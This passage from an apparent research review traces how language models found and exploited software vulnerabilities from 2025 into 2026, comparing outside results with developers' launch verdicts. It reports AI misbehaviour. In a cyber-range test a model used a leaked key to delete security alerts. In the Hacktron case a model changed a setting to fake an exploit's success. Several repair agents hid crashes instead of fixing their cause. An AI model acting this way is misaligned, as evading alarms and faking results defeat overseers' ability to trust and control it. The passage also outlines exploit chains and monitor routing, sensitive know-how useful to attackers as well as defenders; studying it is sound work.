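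Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, analysed the contest's database and all seven systems. Some of the researchers had competed in the final or helped to run it. They count 63 planted flaws in the 48 scored challenges. The organisers wrote most of these themselves, basing them on old flaws, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers. In 16 challenges, the flaws could be anywhere in the program. In the other 32, the systems received a recent code change and had to work out whether it had introduced a flaw.

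In its announcement at the time, DARPA counted 70 planted flaws. The teams had found 54 of them and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. Every team also found at least one real flaw that nobody had planted. Zhang and colleagues put the total at 25 in ten projects, and the systems repaired 12 of the flaws.

All the systems used released models. About 94% of the teams' spending on models went to Anthropic and OpenAI, and the rest to Google and xAI. The security firm Trail of Bits came second. It avoided the most expensive reasoning models because its engineers thought cheaper ones would be good enough if experts first split the work into small, well-defined steps.

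The study also ran ordinary fuzzing on the planted flaws to see what the models added. Fuzzing alone found 34 of the 63, including 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. The finalists found 22 that fuzzing had missed. Many of these required an input in a complicated format, such as a PDF with a form inside it, or text that the program would decode before using. A model can read the decoding code and work backwards to a suitable input. Fifteen of the 22 were in challenges that supplied a code change, so these systems, like Big Sleep in SQLite, did best when they were given a place to start.

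The final ranking is weak evidence of which model or method was best. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points to Trail of Bits' 219.4, largely because its system kept running. One challenge, built from the network analyser Wireshark, needed about a terabyte of disk space and probably crashed two of the other leading systems. Another team lost most of its points for repairs because of a bug in its submission code.

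Automatic counts can also overstate how many repairs work. Two general-purpose repair agents, one of them Anthropic's Claude Code, tried to fix the flaws, and experts read every repair that passed the automatic tests. Between 38% and 46% of those repairs were wrong. Some hid the crash without removing its cause, and others changed what the program did. The two top teams did better, but 16% and 21% of their submitted repairs failed.

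*ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's account, explains that DARPA required the finalists to publish their systems. Anyone could then start from a scaffold that a large team had spent two years building.

### Twelve flaws in one OpenSSL release

A contest can't test whether busy maintainers would accept the results. AISLE, a company that sells an automated system that finds and repairs flaws, has run it against live software since mid-2025. One of its main targets is OpenSSL, the library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort counts 15 OpenSSL CVEs for AISLE, including all 12 in a single release. Some of the flaws were more than 25 years old.

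AISLE has an obvious interest in these numbers, but OpenSSL's advisories support them. The advisory of 27 January 2026 covers 12 flaws and credits AISLE's researchers, who had also reported three the previous September. OpenSSL rated one of the 12 high, one moderate and ten low. Fort describes the worst as a critical flaw scoring 9.8 out of 10, but OpenSSL rated it high, one level below critical.

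The ten flaws were low-severity, but flaws of any kind are very hard to find in OpenSSL. Researchers have reviewed and fuzzed it heavily for more than a decade, since a flaw called Heartbleed exposed the memory of a large share of the world's web servers. No outside finding from 2025 is nearly as strong as evidence of what released models could do inside a good system.

The 15 CVEs are poor evidence about any particular model, though, so they can't be compared with what a developer concluded about a model at launch. AISLE uses several models, and Fort says only that the best one varies by task and that the company got its best results with models other than Anthropic's. AISLE also hasn't published how many false reports its staff rejected before contacting OpenSSL, or what the search cost.

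AISLE's later work gives some idea of how much the results depend on the model. By July 2026, the company had listed 287 CVEs in 78 projects. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten cheap models could rediscover 95 of them. The best, OpenAI's small GPT-5.6 luna, found 65 in four passes, and all ten together found 85. On average, a single pass found only about two thirds of what the same model found in four, so here too a single attempt understated what a model could find.

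But the researchers told each model which files to examine, usually about 900 lines in total, and always included the faulty one. AISLE's system had already found all 95 flaws, so the test leaves out any that were too hard for that system. The result is good evidence that cheap models can recognise such flaws, but very little evidence that they could find them in OpenSSL unaided. The C programs, including OpenSSL, were by far the hardest. The typical model found 31% of the flaws in C and 81% of those in JavaScript.

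Nie, Li and colleagues (2025), in *VulnLLM-R*, trained their own model to find vulnerabilities. It has seven billion parameters and is small enough to run on a good desktop computer. With a scaffold that collected the relevant code for each function, it found 15 zero-days in five popular projects. A developer that tests only its own largest model before launch will not learn what people can build from small models that anyone can download.

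### What curl's maintainers received

A small group of people maintains curl, a program for transferring data that runs in billions of devices. In September 2025, the security researcher Joshua Rogers sent them a long list of suspected bugs, which he had found with commercial scanners built on language models. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, praised the list publicly, and the project soon made about 50 fixes from it. Most were small bugs and not vulnerabilities. AISLE counts another five curl CVEs of its own. (Rogers is also a co-author of the HoF-Bench paper, so the two are no longer independent.)

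At the same time, curl was overwhelmed by false reports. Since 2019 it had paid more than $100,000 in rewards for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. Stenberg wrote that more than 15% of reports had been real in earlier years, but that the share fell below 5% in 2025. Many of the false reports were plausible-looking chatbot text that the senders had apparently not checked. The project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026, the same week that OpenSSL published the 12 flaws AISLE had found.

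With only 5% of reports real, the maintainers read 19 false reports for every real one. Heelan's ratio was about 50 to 1 in the longer version of his test, but he had chosen to check the results himself. A person who pastes a chatbot's answer into a report form spends a minute on it and leaves somebody else an hour's work, and the chance of a reward made this worth trying. Rogers and AISLE had done most of the work of separating real findings from false ones before they wrote to anyone.

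A model that is right once in twenty times is quite valuable to an expert, or to an attacker who can test each idea on a private copy of the program, even though it is useless to a volunteer maintainer. The large number of bad reports therefore doesn't show that the models were weak.

### The verdicts at launch

The developers had not judged any of the main 2025 models behind these results to be over a cyber threshold. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cyber capability in February 2026, with GPT-5.3-Codex.

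| Model | Launch | Developer's verdict on hacking | Outside result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Spring 2025 | Below the threshold, but past the alert threshold | Found 1 of 40 BountyBench flaws and exploited 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | No cyber threshold to reach | 17.9% on CyberGym |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Below High | 22.0% on a CyberGym sample, and 22 zero-days in an open search |
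| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | Below High, with later models expected to reach it soon | Helped to find a flaw in React |

Google gave the earliest warning. *Gemini 2.5* reports a significant increase in some of Gemini 2.5 Pro's dangerous capabilities, though none reached a critical level. In cybersecurity, the model had passed the alert threshold that Google sets below the critical level. Google thought a revised version might reach that level within months and began putting a response plan in place. Gemini 2.5 Pro did not stand out in the outside tests, so Google's own evaluations seem to have detected the trend before outsiders had much evidence of it.

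Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than any earlier model because it was concerned about biological and chemical weapons, not hacking.

Of the developers' verdicts, the open search in CyberGym most directly tests OpenAI's rating of GPT-5 as below High. GPT-5 automatically found vulnerabilities in widely used programs, though at a low rate. It did not build exploits, which the High level also requires, and people had to sort the 56 crashes into 22 flaws. The rating therefore still looks right, but GPT-5 was closer to High than a reader would have guessed from its 27% score on capture-the-flag challenges.

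OpenAI was much more explicit when it launched GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 19 November 2025. It called the model the most capable in cybersecurity that it had deployed, and said it expected its models to cross the High threshold soon.

The outside evidence came about three weeks later. On 3 December, the developers of React, a widely used toolkit for building websites, disclosed a severe flaw that let attackers run code on other people's servers. Andrew MacPherson, a security engineer at the company Privy, used GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to study the flaw. According to OpenAI, he first asked the model to examine the fix, then rephrased the request many times, but neither approach worked. He then had it set up a local copy of React, consider which parts an attacker could reach, and send those parts many malformed requests.

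Within a week, the unexpected behaviour this produced had led him to new flaws. React published three on 11 December and credited MacPherson with one, which could make a server send back the source code of some of its own functions. It was much less serious than the flaw he had started from.

OpenAI published this account on 18 December, when it announced a later coding model, GPT-5.2-Codex, so it had a reason to overstate the earlier model's part. Even in this account, MacPherson chose the target, supplied the method after the model had failed twice, and judged which results deserved attention. The find is consistent with OpenAI's judgment that the model was strong but below High. But OpenAI's warning was about when its models would cross a threshold. A website owner who read it in November would not have learned that a skilled person could already use the earlier model to find new flaws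 in React.

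## Early 2026: released models write working exploits

By the end of 2025, outside researchers had used released models to find dozens of new memory errors, but the published cases mostly ended with a crash or a written report. Turning such an error into control of a program with modern defences still took a specialist. In January 2026 Sean Heelan, who had found a Linux kernel flaw with o3 the year before, tested whether two newer models could do it. *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* describes the agents he built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December.

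### Six ways to attack QuickJS

QuickJS is a small interpreter that runs JavaScript code. Another of Heelan's agents, also running Opus 4.5, had found a zero-day in it. He gave the exploit-writing agents a bug report and a proof of concept, according to *Anamnesis*, the code and notes he published with the experiment. The agents therefore did not have to find the flaw, but there was no existing exploit for them to copy.

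Heelan set six scenarios with different defences and goals. An agent might have to open a shell (a command prompt on the machine), write a file, or connect to a server the attacker controlled. He sometimes also ruled out shortcuts, such as relying on fixed positions in memory.

The agents produced more than 40 distinct exploits. GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 solved four. Both models first read the source code, used a debugger and experimented until they could use the flaw to read and change QuickJS's memory at will. Heelan gave each agent ten runs of up to 30 million tokens, which cost about $30 a run for Opus 4.5. Most solutions took less than an hour.

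In the hardest scenario, GPT-5.2 had to write specified text to a specified place on the disk. Heelan had removed all of QuickJS's built-in file functions, and a sandbox stopped it from starting a shell. The processor also kept a protected copy of functions' return addresses, which blocks a standard way of linking together pieces of a program's existing code. GPT-5.2 instead chained seven function calls that ran as the program shut down. The successful run used 50 million tokens, took a little over three hours and cost about $50. Heelan had four agents working in parallel, so he put the true cost nearer $150.

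Heelan cautioned that QuickJS has about a tenth as much code as the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox, and is at most a tenth as complex. He also noted that the agents used known gaps in the defences, as human exploit writers normally do, and didn't break any defence in a new way. He hadn't seen the seven-call chain before and couldn't find it written down anywhere, but he suspected that some professionals already knew it.

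### Why exploits suit mass search

Heelan used a test program to check which exploits worked, so he didn't have to read the agents' claims. When the goal was a shell, the program listened for a connection on the same machine, ran QuickJS with the exploit, and sent a command that would make the connection if the exploit had started a shell. QuickJS can't normally open network connections or start other programs, so a connection showed that the exploit had worked.

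With o3, the time Heelan needed to read reports had limited how many runs were useful. Here a failed run used up only tokens. As the scenarios got harder, he could still get solutions by spending more, and he reports that he ran out of budget while the models were still finding them. He concluded that a state's or a gang's ability to write exploits might soon be limited by the number of tokens it could afford rather than the number of hackers it employed.

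Heelan thought his experiment gave less information about the rest of an intrusion. An exploit writer can fail many times on a private copy of the target, but inside a company's network one mistake may alert the defenders. He suggested watching for companies that sell agents to run large computer systems unsupervised, since that work also involves mistakes that can't be undone, such as deleting a database. He didn't know of any company that had fully automated that job.

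### The assessments of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2

Both developers had published their verdicts within the previous two months or so.

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag challenges | 82% of single attempts on Cybench, a public set | Strong, but short of the score OpenAI required |
| Known flaws in real software | 50.6% on CyberGym | 11 points below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on CVE-Bench |
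| Simulated networks | First unassisted success by a Claude model | 6 of 9 scenarios |
| Outside testers before launch | US and UK government institutes | Irregular |
| Verdict | No "catastrophically risky capabilities" | No "plausible chance" of reaching High |
| QuickJS scenarios solved after launch | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

The system card for Opus 4.5 explains why Anthropic had no cyber threshold to apply. Anthropic defines "catastrophic" as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage from a single incident, and it was very unsure whether a cyberattack could cause that much harm. An exploit for a small interpreter falls far short of that, so Heelan's result doesn't contradict the verdict. But because the verdict was about catastrophe, it gave readers little idea of what a competent person could do with the model.

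OpenAI counts a model as High if it can write zero-day exploits that work remotely against well-defended systems. Heelan showed GPT-5.2 writing zero-day exploits that got through several layers of real defences. He had supplied the flaw, and QuickJS is not well defended in the way a browser is, so "below High" still looks correct. But "no plausible chance" was too confident for a model that could do this much of the task for $50.

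OpenAI's own tests gave some reason for caution. GPT-5.2 passed a range built around an online retailer, apparently the same one o3 had failed in April. Irregular scored GPT-5.2 at 83% on vulnerability research and exploitation, up from 29% for o3, though it may have changed the challenges in between. OpenAI again called its results a lower bound.

### More tokens, harder targets

Heelan thought nobody had a clear idea of what the current models could do. He wrote that capture-the-flag challenges, artificial programs and old vulnerabilities "just aren't that informative" about finding and exploiting zero-days in hard targets. He asked developers to run their next models against software such as the Linux kernel and Firefox, and to publish how many billions of tokens they used and how many exploits they got. He would be satisfied with a result of zero if the number of tokens was very large,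 because a failure after a small effort doesn't show much.

He also wanted government institutes to look for gaps in the companies' tests. As an example, he said he was almost certain that an agent running either model could produce working exploits for many home routers and internet-connected cameras in less than a week, though he hadn't tried it.

OpenAI also criticised capture-the-flag challenges, warning that a model could do well on them and still be unable to run a whole attack against a messy, defended real network. Heelan worried instead that a model's scores on puzzles would not show what it could do to real software. Both can be right, since the challenges may overstate a model's skill at complete operations and understate its skill at writing exploits.

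### OpenAI's first High rating

On 5 February 2026, less than two months after the GPT-5.2 assessment, OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had again predicted this in December, when it launched GPT-5.2-Codex.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the model's High rating for cybersecurity as a precaution. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model had reached that level, but couldn't rule it out because the model was the first to pass all three of the company's warning tests. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put it more firmly, calling it the first model that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026).

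Scores on two of the three tests barely changed. GPT-5.3-Codex matched GPT-5.2-Codex on professional capture-the-flag challenges and scored 90% on CVE-Bench, compared with 87% for the older model. OpenAI ran 34 CVE-Bench tasks three times each, so the gap is about three attempts out of 102, on the version of the benchmark with the faulty graders. OpenAI explained that GPT-5.2-Codex had lacked the necessary "operational consistency", which it uses CVE-Bench to measure, so that judgment may have rested on this small gap.

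The cyber range gave much better evidence. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of 15 scenarios and GPT-5.2-Codex passed 8. In one scenario, the model had to detect that a server was running a modified program, find a copy of it, find a flaw in the compiled code, and use that flaw to take over the server. Earlier models had managed this only when OpenAI gave them the memory addresses they needed, but GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded without being given them.

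The model also found mistakes in the range. In a scenario that tested whether it could avoid detection, it set off too many alarms, and the range blocked it from finishing. It then found a key that OpenAI had accidentally left in a log, used the key to get into the alarm system, deleted the alerts and completed the task. After OpenAI fixed the mistake, the model failed the scenario. It also failed every task in a harder set from Irregular, which tests planning and recovery over several stages of an attack.

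Irregular's results also suggest that skill at writing exploits did not set GPT-5.3-Codex apart from GPT-5.2. GPT-5.3-Codex averaged 72% on vulnerability research and exploitation, below the 80% that GPT-5.2 scored when Irregular retested it for comparison. The two models ran in different scaffolds, so the gap may not mean much. But OpenAI's case for treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High rested mainly on whole operations, and GPT-5.2 stayed below the threshold even though it had solved all of Heelan's scenarios.

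OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a guide for users, explains that automatic monitors send high-risk requests to a "less cyber-capable model" instead of GPT-5.3-Codex. That model was GPT-5.2. Switching models may make a whole attack harder to automate, but on Heelan's evidence it would be a weak obstacle to someone who already had a flaw and wanted an exploit. OpenAI also trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse clearly harmful requests and asked frequent users of its riskier abilities to verify their identity. A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) announced safeguards for High capability on a general-purpose model for the first time.

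### Five hundred flaws on launch day

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 on the same day as GPT-5.3-Codex. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic reported that they had used Opus 4.6 to find more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities in open-source software. They put it in a virtual machine with the latest versions of the programs and ordinary tools, including debuggers and fuzzers, but gave it no special scaffold and no instructions on how to use the tools.

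The team concentrated on memory errors because a crash is easy to confirm. The model sorted the crashes and removed duplicates, then people checked every vulnerability before reporting it. Anthropic's researchers did the checking at first, and the company hired outside researchers as the number of vulnerabilities grew.

The model tried fuzzing Ghostscript, which processes PDF files, and then reading its code, but neither worked. It then searched the record of past changes, found one that had fixed a security problem, and looked for other places in the code that needed the same fix. It found such a place and built a file that crashed the program. Google's Big Sleep team had used this method on SQLite in 2024, but in that case people chose the method and supplied the code changes.

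Opus 4.6 also found a vulnerability in CGIF, a library for making GIF images. CGIF's programmers had assumed that compressed data always takes up less space than the original, which is nearly always true. But the compression method keeps a table of repeated patterns and inserts an extra marker when the table fills up. Opus 4.6 worked out that an image that kept filling the table would be larger after compression than before and would overflow the space set aside for it. A fuzzer could run every line of CGIF's code and still miss this bug, because triggering it takes a very particular sequence of steps.

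The zero-days were in real programs that people had fuzzed for years, which was close to what Heelan had asked for less than three weeks earlier. But Carlini and colleagues didn't publish how many tokens they used, how many projects they searched or what share of the crashes turned out to be harmless. "High-severity" was also Anthropic's own label at that stage.

Anthropic wrote in the system card that Opus 4.6 had "saturated" the company's cyber tests, so they could no longer track progress. The model solved all the network challenges and succeeded in 93% of single attempts on Cybench, but it failed two of the seven challenges on exploiting insecure programs on a remote server. Anthropic added that it had also failed many of the hardest tasks in internal testing. The company also saw signs of abilities it had expected "further in the future", but did not name them.

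The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Opus 4.6 for a week before launch and found new vulnerabilities in open- and closed-source software. Its analyses used tens of millions of tokens. One successful run of Heelan's hardest scenario had used 50 million, so this test, though unusually realistic, was small by the standard he had proposed.

For its February verdict, OpenAI relied on its three tests and Irregular's work, while Anthropic relied on its evaluations, internal testing and outside intelligence about attackers. Neither company cited an independent researcher's finding as a reason. OpenAI had cited an outside discovery, from Andrew MacPherson's work on React, in a December launch announcement, but as an example of how useful its models were to defenders.

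### From an interpreter to a browser

Heelan's first caveat, that a browser might be much harder than QuickJS, was tested within weeks. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to search Firefox for vulnerabilities for two weeks. The model found its first use-after-free in the browser's JavaScript engine within twenty minutes. The team submitted 112 reports, which led to the identification of 22 vulnerabilities. Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity.

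Anthropic then asked Opus 4.6 to exploit the vulnerabilities it had found, which required reading and writing a file on the target machine. The team ran the test several hundred times at a cost of about $4,000, and the model built working exploits in two cases, or about $2,000 per exploit. Both worked only because Anthropic had switched off some of Firefox's defences, including the sandbox. The result supports Heelan's caution. The gap between finding and exploiting vulnerabilities soon narrowed with Claude Mythos Preview. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) call its skill at developing exploits "a step-change".

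Ben Asher and colleagues also mention that Anthropic noticed in late 2025 that Opus 4.5 was "close to solving all tasks" in CyberGym. The model's system card had given its score as 50.6%, based on single attempts with extended thinking switched off. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference, but more attempts or more reasoning may account for it. Either way, Anthropic's staff seem to have thought the model much more capable than a reader could have known from the card.

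The security company Hacktron got further with a browser that spring, with a lot of human help. One of its researchers used Opus 4.6 to attack the copy of Chrome built into the chat program Discord. This copy was nine major versions out of date, and Discord ran its main window without the browser's outer sandbox, so the researcher needed two flaws instead of three. Both were one-days, and the first had no public exploit, so the model built one from the code change that fixed the flaw. It adapted a published technique for the second.

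The finished chain opened the calculator, a standard harmless way to show that an attacker can run any program. Building the chain took a week, 2.3 billion tokens and $2,283, about 46 times the cost of Heelan's hardest successful run. A real attacker would also have needed a flaw in Discord's website to deliver it.

The researcher also spent about 20 hours guiding the model. It tried 27 approaches that failed when it was left to choose among the known flaws, and he eventually picked both flaws himself. It guessed at memory layouts instead of checking them and forgot what it had already tried. It once changed a setting so that it could open the calculator without exploiting anything.

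The researcher did more than the "purely operational" work that Hacktron describes. When the model got stuck on something he didn't understand, he had to learn it and then give the model very specific directions. Someone without his background probably couldn't have done this. With his time valued at $4,000, the exploit cost $6,283, less than the $10,000 that Google pays for some exploits of Chrome's JavaScript engine.

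### Simple prompts and eight models

In spring 2026 Forescout, another security company, repeated a 2025 comparison of models to find out what an inexperienced attacker could do. Two tasks required spotting a flaw in a short program, and two required exploiting one. In 2025, 55% of the models had failed the spotting tasks and 93% had failed the exploit tasks. In 2026 all eight models spotted the flaws, and four wrote the simpler exploit. Only Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model that anyone can download, wrote the harder one.

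These percentages overstate how much the models improved. Forescout tested 50 models in 2025, including some poor ones sold on criminal forums, but chose eight strong ones in 2026. The 2026 models also worked as agents with a command line, while in 2025 a researcher carried out the models' instructions by hand. The exploitation tasks came from a public hacking game, so some solutions may have been in the training data.

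For a more realistic test, Forescout used an old version of OpenNDS, which runs the login pages of public Wi-Fi networks. Its staff had already found flaws in this version by hand. They removed some of the easier ones and asked each model five times for a critical flaw that would let an attacker run code remotely. Of the 40 runs, 5 found one, 28 ended in false positives and 7 missed the flaws. Kimi K2.5, which had done well at writing exploits, gave a false positive in all five of its runs.

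Opus 4.6 accounted for three of the five successes. In one, it found a new flaw that Forescout's staff and every other model had missed. In the other two, it found a flaw published in 2023, which it may have partly memorized, since it repeated a detail from the public description that differed from Forescout's own analysis. In its two failed runs, it attached the same CVE number to a problem that didn't exist.

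Forescout then searched the latest version of OpenNDS with RAPTOR, an open-source scaffold that combines Claude with conventional code scanners. RAPTOR raised 72 alerts and rejected 66 of them. A second Claude agent tested the remaining six on a running copy and rejected four. The last two were real, new vulnerabilities, and a workflow of Forescout's own found a third. People chose the target, set up the running copy and wrote the extra search rules, but the software did most of the sorting that had taken up Heelan's time in 2025.

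GPT-5.3-Codex did badly on tasks that went beyond spotting a flaw in a short program. It refused both exploitation tasks, and in four of its five runs on OpenNDS it concluded that there was no critical flaw. Forescout counted the refusals as failures, which makes sense for a study of what an attacker can get from a product. OpenAI counts refusals as successes when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, so that they don't hide what the model can do. As developers added safeguards to their strongest models, outside researchers' results became a less reliable guide to what those models could do without the safeguards.

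## April to December 2026: restricted models and what released ones could already do

Until the spring of 2026, developers had usually made cautious claims about a model's hacking ability at launch, and outsiders later got better results from it. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic instead began with a strong claim, announcing that it would not put Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, on general sale because of its hacking ability. Some outside researchers replied that models already on sale could do much of the same work.

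Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a limited group of technology companies and open-source developers through Project Glasswing, with up to $100 million in usage credits. It wanted them to repair important software before models of similar ability became widely available. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, so the company restricted the model on its own judgement. Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic later explained that they had been most concerned by the model's ability to turn flaws into parts of an exploit and join them into a complete attack.

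### What Anthropic reported

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. Using a simple scaffold, they put a program and its source code in a container with no internet access, started Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and gave it a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability.

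The team pointed each run at a different file so that the runs wouldn't all find the same flaw. The model had already scored the files from 1 to 5 for how likely they were to contain something interesting, and the team started with the highest-scoring ones. Another copy of the model then judged whether each reported flaw was real and worth attention. People chose the software, but for almost all the flaws they gave no help after the first prompt.

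The team ran Anthropic's released models on some of the same tasks. In the Firefox experiment from earlier in the year, Opus 4.6 had built a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did it 181 times. (That is a count of successful attempts, many of them on the same flaws.)

A second comparison covered about 7,000 entry points in roughly 1,000 open-source projects, with one run at each. The team graded the worst crash from each run on a five-level scale, with level 5 meaning complete control of the program. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each produced one crash at level 3 and none above it. Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten fully patched programs.

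Carlini and colleagues put Opus 4.6's success rate at building exploits on its own at "near-0%". The older Opus 4.5 did much better in Heelan's January experiment, solving four of six exploit scenarios, but Heelan used a far easier target (QuickJS rather than Firefox) and spent more on each run. The near-0% figure is therefore best read as applying to hard targets and small budgets.

Readers could not verify much of the rest because the team could describe only a few of the flaws; more than 99% were still unpatched. For some of the others, it published cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints of documents that will let anyone check later that Anthropic had the documents in April. Contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases.

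### The OpenBSD flaw

One published example, a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, became central to the dispute that followed. OpenBSD is an operating system known mainly for its security.

Computers on the internet number the bytes they send, and the receiver acknowledges what has arrived. With selective acknowledgement, a receiver can report that bytes 15 to 20 arrived even though 11 to 14 did not. The sender keeps a list of these gaps, called holes. OpenBSD deletes a hole from the list when a new acknowledgement covers it, and adds one at the end when an acknowledgement reveals a gap beyond the existing ones.

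If a single acknowledgement deletes the only hole and adds a new one, OpenBSD tries to attach the new hole to a list entry that no longer exists, and the machine crashes. This should be impossible, because the acknowledged range would have to start both at or before the hole and after the highest byte acknowledged so far.

Two smaller mistakes made it possible. OpenBSD checked that the end of the range was plausible but didn't check the start, so an attacker could set the start to any number. It also decided whether byte *a* came before byte *b* by computing *a* − *b* as a signed 32-bit number and checking whether the result was negative, which works only if the two numbers are less than 2^31 (about 2.1 billion) apart. Anyone who could open a connection to the machine could therefore crash it by setting the start about that far from the real data, which made both conditions true at once.

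Carlini and colleagues made about a thousand runs on OpenBSD for under $20,000 in total, which also produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it.

### Eight cheap models and one function

Within two days, Fort, the chief scientist of AISLE, had tested whether cheap models could recognise the flaws that Anthropic had presented. He gave eight models, most of which anyone can download, a single function from the network file-sharing code of FreeBSD, another operating system. Mythos Preview had found a 17-year-old flaw in that function and written an exploit that gave an outsider full control of the machine. The function copies up to 400 bytes from a network message into a space with fewer than 100 bytes left.

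All eight models detected the FreeBSD flaw, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw was much harder. Only GPT-OSS-120b, a free model from OpenAI, identified the whole chain of mistakes. Kimi K2 identified part of it, and Qwen3 32B, which had done well on FreeBSD, wrongly classified the code as secure.

A third test used a few lines of Java that look like a textbook SQL injection but are harmless because the program discards the user's input. OpenAI's o3 and OpenAI's smallest free model identified the code as harmless, but GPT-OSS-120b did not. Fort concluded that no model was best at everything and that the advantage lay in the system around the model.

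Fort also asked the models how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw. The attack Anthropic described needs more than 1,000 bytes, but the flaw leaves room for only about 300. Mythos Preview split the attack across 15 requests. None of the cheap models proposed this. Several suggested other ways around the limit, which Fort considered plausible but did not test.

Fort had done the searching before the models started, so his test measured whether they could recognize a vulnerability, as he acknowledged in his caveats. He also gave them hints. For OpenBSD, he told them to think about what happens when the byte numbers wrap around, which is the least obvious step in the chain.

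Semgrep, a company that sells code-scanning tools, ran a test closer to Anthropic's. It gave several models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the right file and a general instruction to find vulnerabilities. None of them identified either flaw, and most still failed when Semgrep named the function.

Another objection came from a reader, Chase Brower, who found that one of the cheap models still reported a vulnerability when given the repaired FreeBSD function. Fort then ran six of the models three times on the vulnerable function and three times on the repaired one.

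| Model | Flaw reported in the flawed function | Flaw reported in the repaired function |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Codestral | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The last three models gave the same verdict every time, so their verdicts gave no information about whether the flaw was there. They did calculate roughly how far the data would overflow. But when they flagged the repaired code, the reason they gave was mostly that the length might be negative, which is impossible for the type of number FreeBSD uses. Even GPT-OSS-120b's clean record is weak evidence, because a model that wrongly flagged the repaired function half the time would still pass three runs in a row one time in eight.

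Fort replied that false alarms were why the surrounding system mattered. A good scaffold selects the code for the model to read and then rejects the model's mistakes, and AISLE's scaffold had already found flaws in hardened projects, including the OpenSSL flaws. In a later AISLE test, the scaffold narrowed down the code and cheap models rediscovered the FreeBSD flaw. AISLE did not claim the same result for the OpenBSD flaw.

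AISLE's best evidence came from curl, one of the most heavily checked programs. A scan with Mythos Preview in May produced one low-severity vulnerability and four reports that were not vulnerabilities. AISLE's system then did a real search of the repaired code and found six more flaws that received CVEs, all of which Mythos Preview had missed. This is good evidence that a specialist's system can beat one scan with a stronger model. It shows little about cheap models, because AISLE's system is not limited to them.

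### Finding flaws and exploiting them

In June, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The review reaches different conclusions about finding flaws and about exploiting them.

On exploits, it combined about fifteen tests into one index and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and that GPT-5.5, which anyone could use, was about three months ahead. The uncertainty ranges overlap (3 to 13 months for Mythos Preview, 1 to 5 for GPT-5.5), so the size of the gap is less certain than the finding that Mythos Preview was further ahead.

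Some sceptics had pointed out that the two models had similar scores. Epoch AI traced this partly to some testers having used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners in April. Scores on several of the tests were also so close to the maximum that a better model could not score much higher.

It was much less clear whether Mythos Preview was better than older models at finding flaws. Together, 21 large organisations recorded 262% more serious vulnerabilities in May than the 2025 average, and Mozilla rated the model as highly as elite human researchers. But Anthropic had just given out a large sum in credits to look for flaws, and older models might have found many of these vulnerabilities with the same funding. Daniel Stenberg of curl saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found better flaws than the AI tools his project already used. Epoch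 AI thought the model's clearer advantages were fewer false positives and better judgement of which flaws mattered.

### Exploits from patches

Anthropic staff made the most direct measurement of Mythos Preview's lead over the models on sale. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models could write exploits for one-days, which are flaws that already have a published patch, when they started from that patch. The patch shows where the flaw was, so the models had little searching to do.

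The first set contained 18 fixes to Firefox's JavaScript engine. Each model received the changed lines of code, Mozilla's severity rating, and copies of the engine from before and after the fix, but had no internet access. It first had to write a proof of concept that crashed only the old copy, then an exploit that read a secret from a file scripts can't normally reach.

The second set contained 21 flaws in the Windows kernel. Microsoft doesn't publish the source code, so the models worked from the compiled programs, an automatic reconstruction of the code, and Microsoft's short advisory. A successful exploit had to give an ordinary user the privileges of SYSTEM, an account with full control of the machine.

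| Task | Opus 4.8 (released) | Mythos Preview (restricted) |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox: crashes from 18 patches | 11 | 14 |
| Firefox: working exploits | 2 | 8 |
| Windows: crashes from 21 patches | 15 | 18 |
| Windows: working exploits | 0 | 8 |

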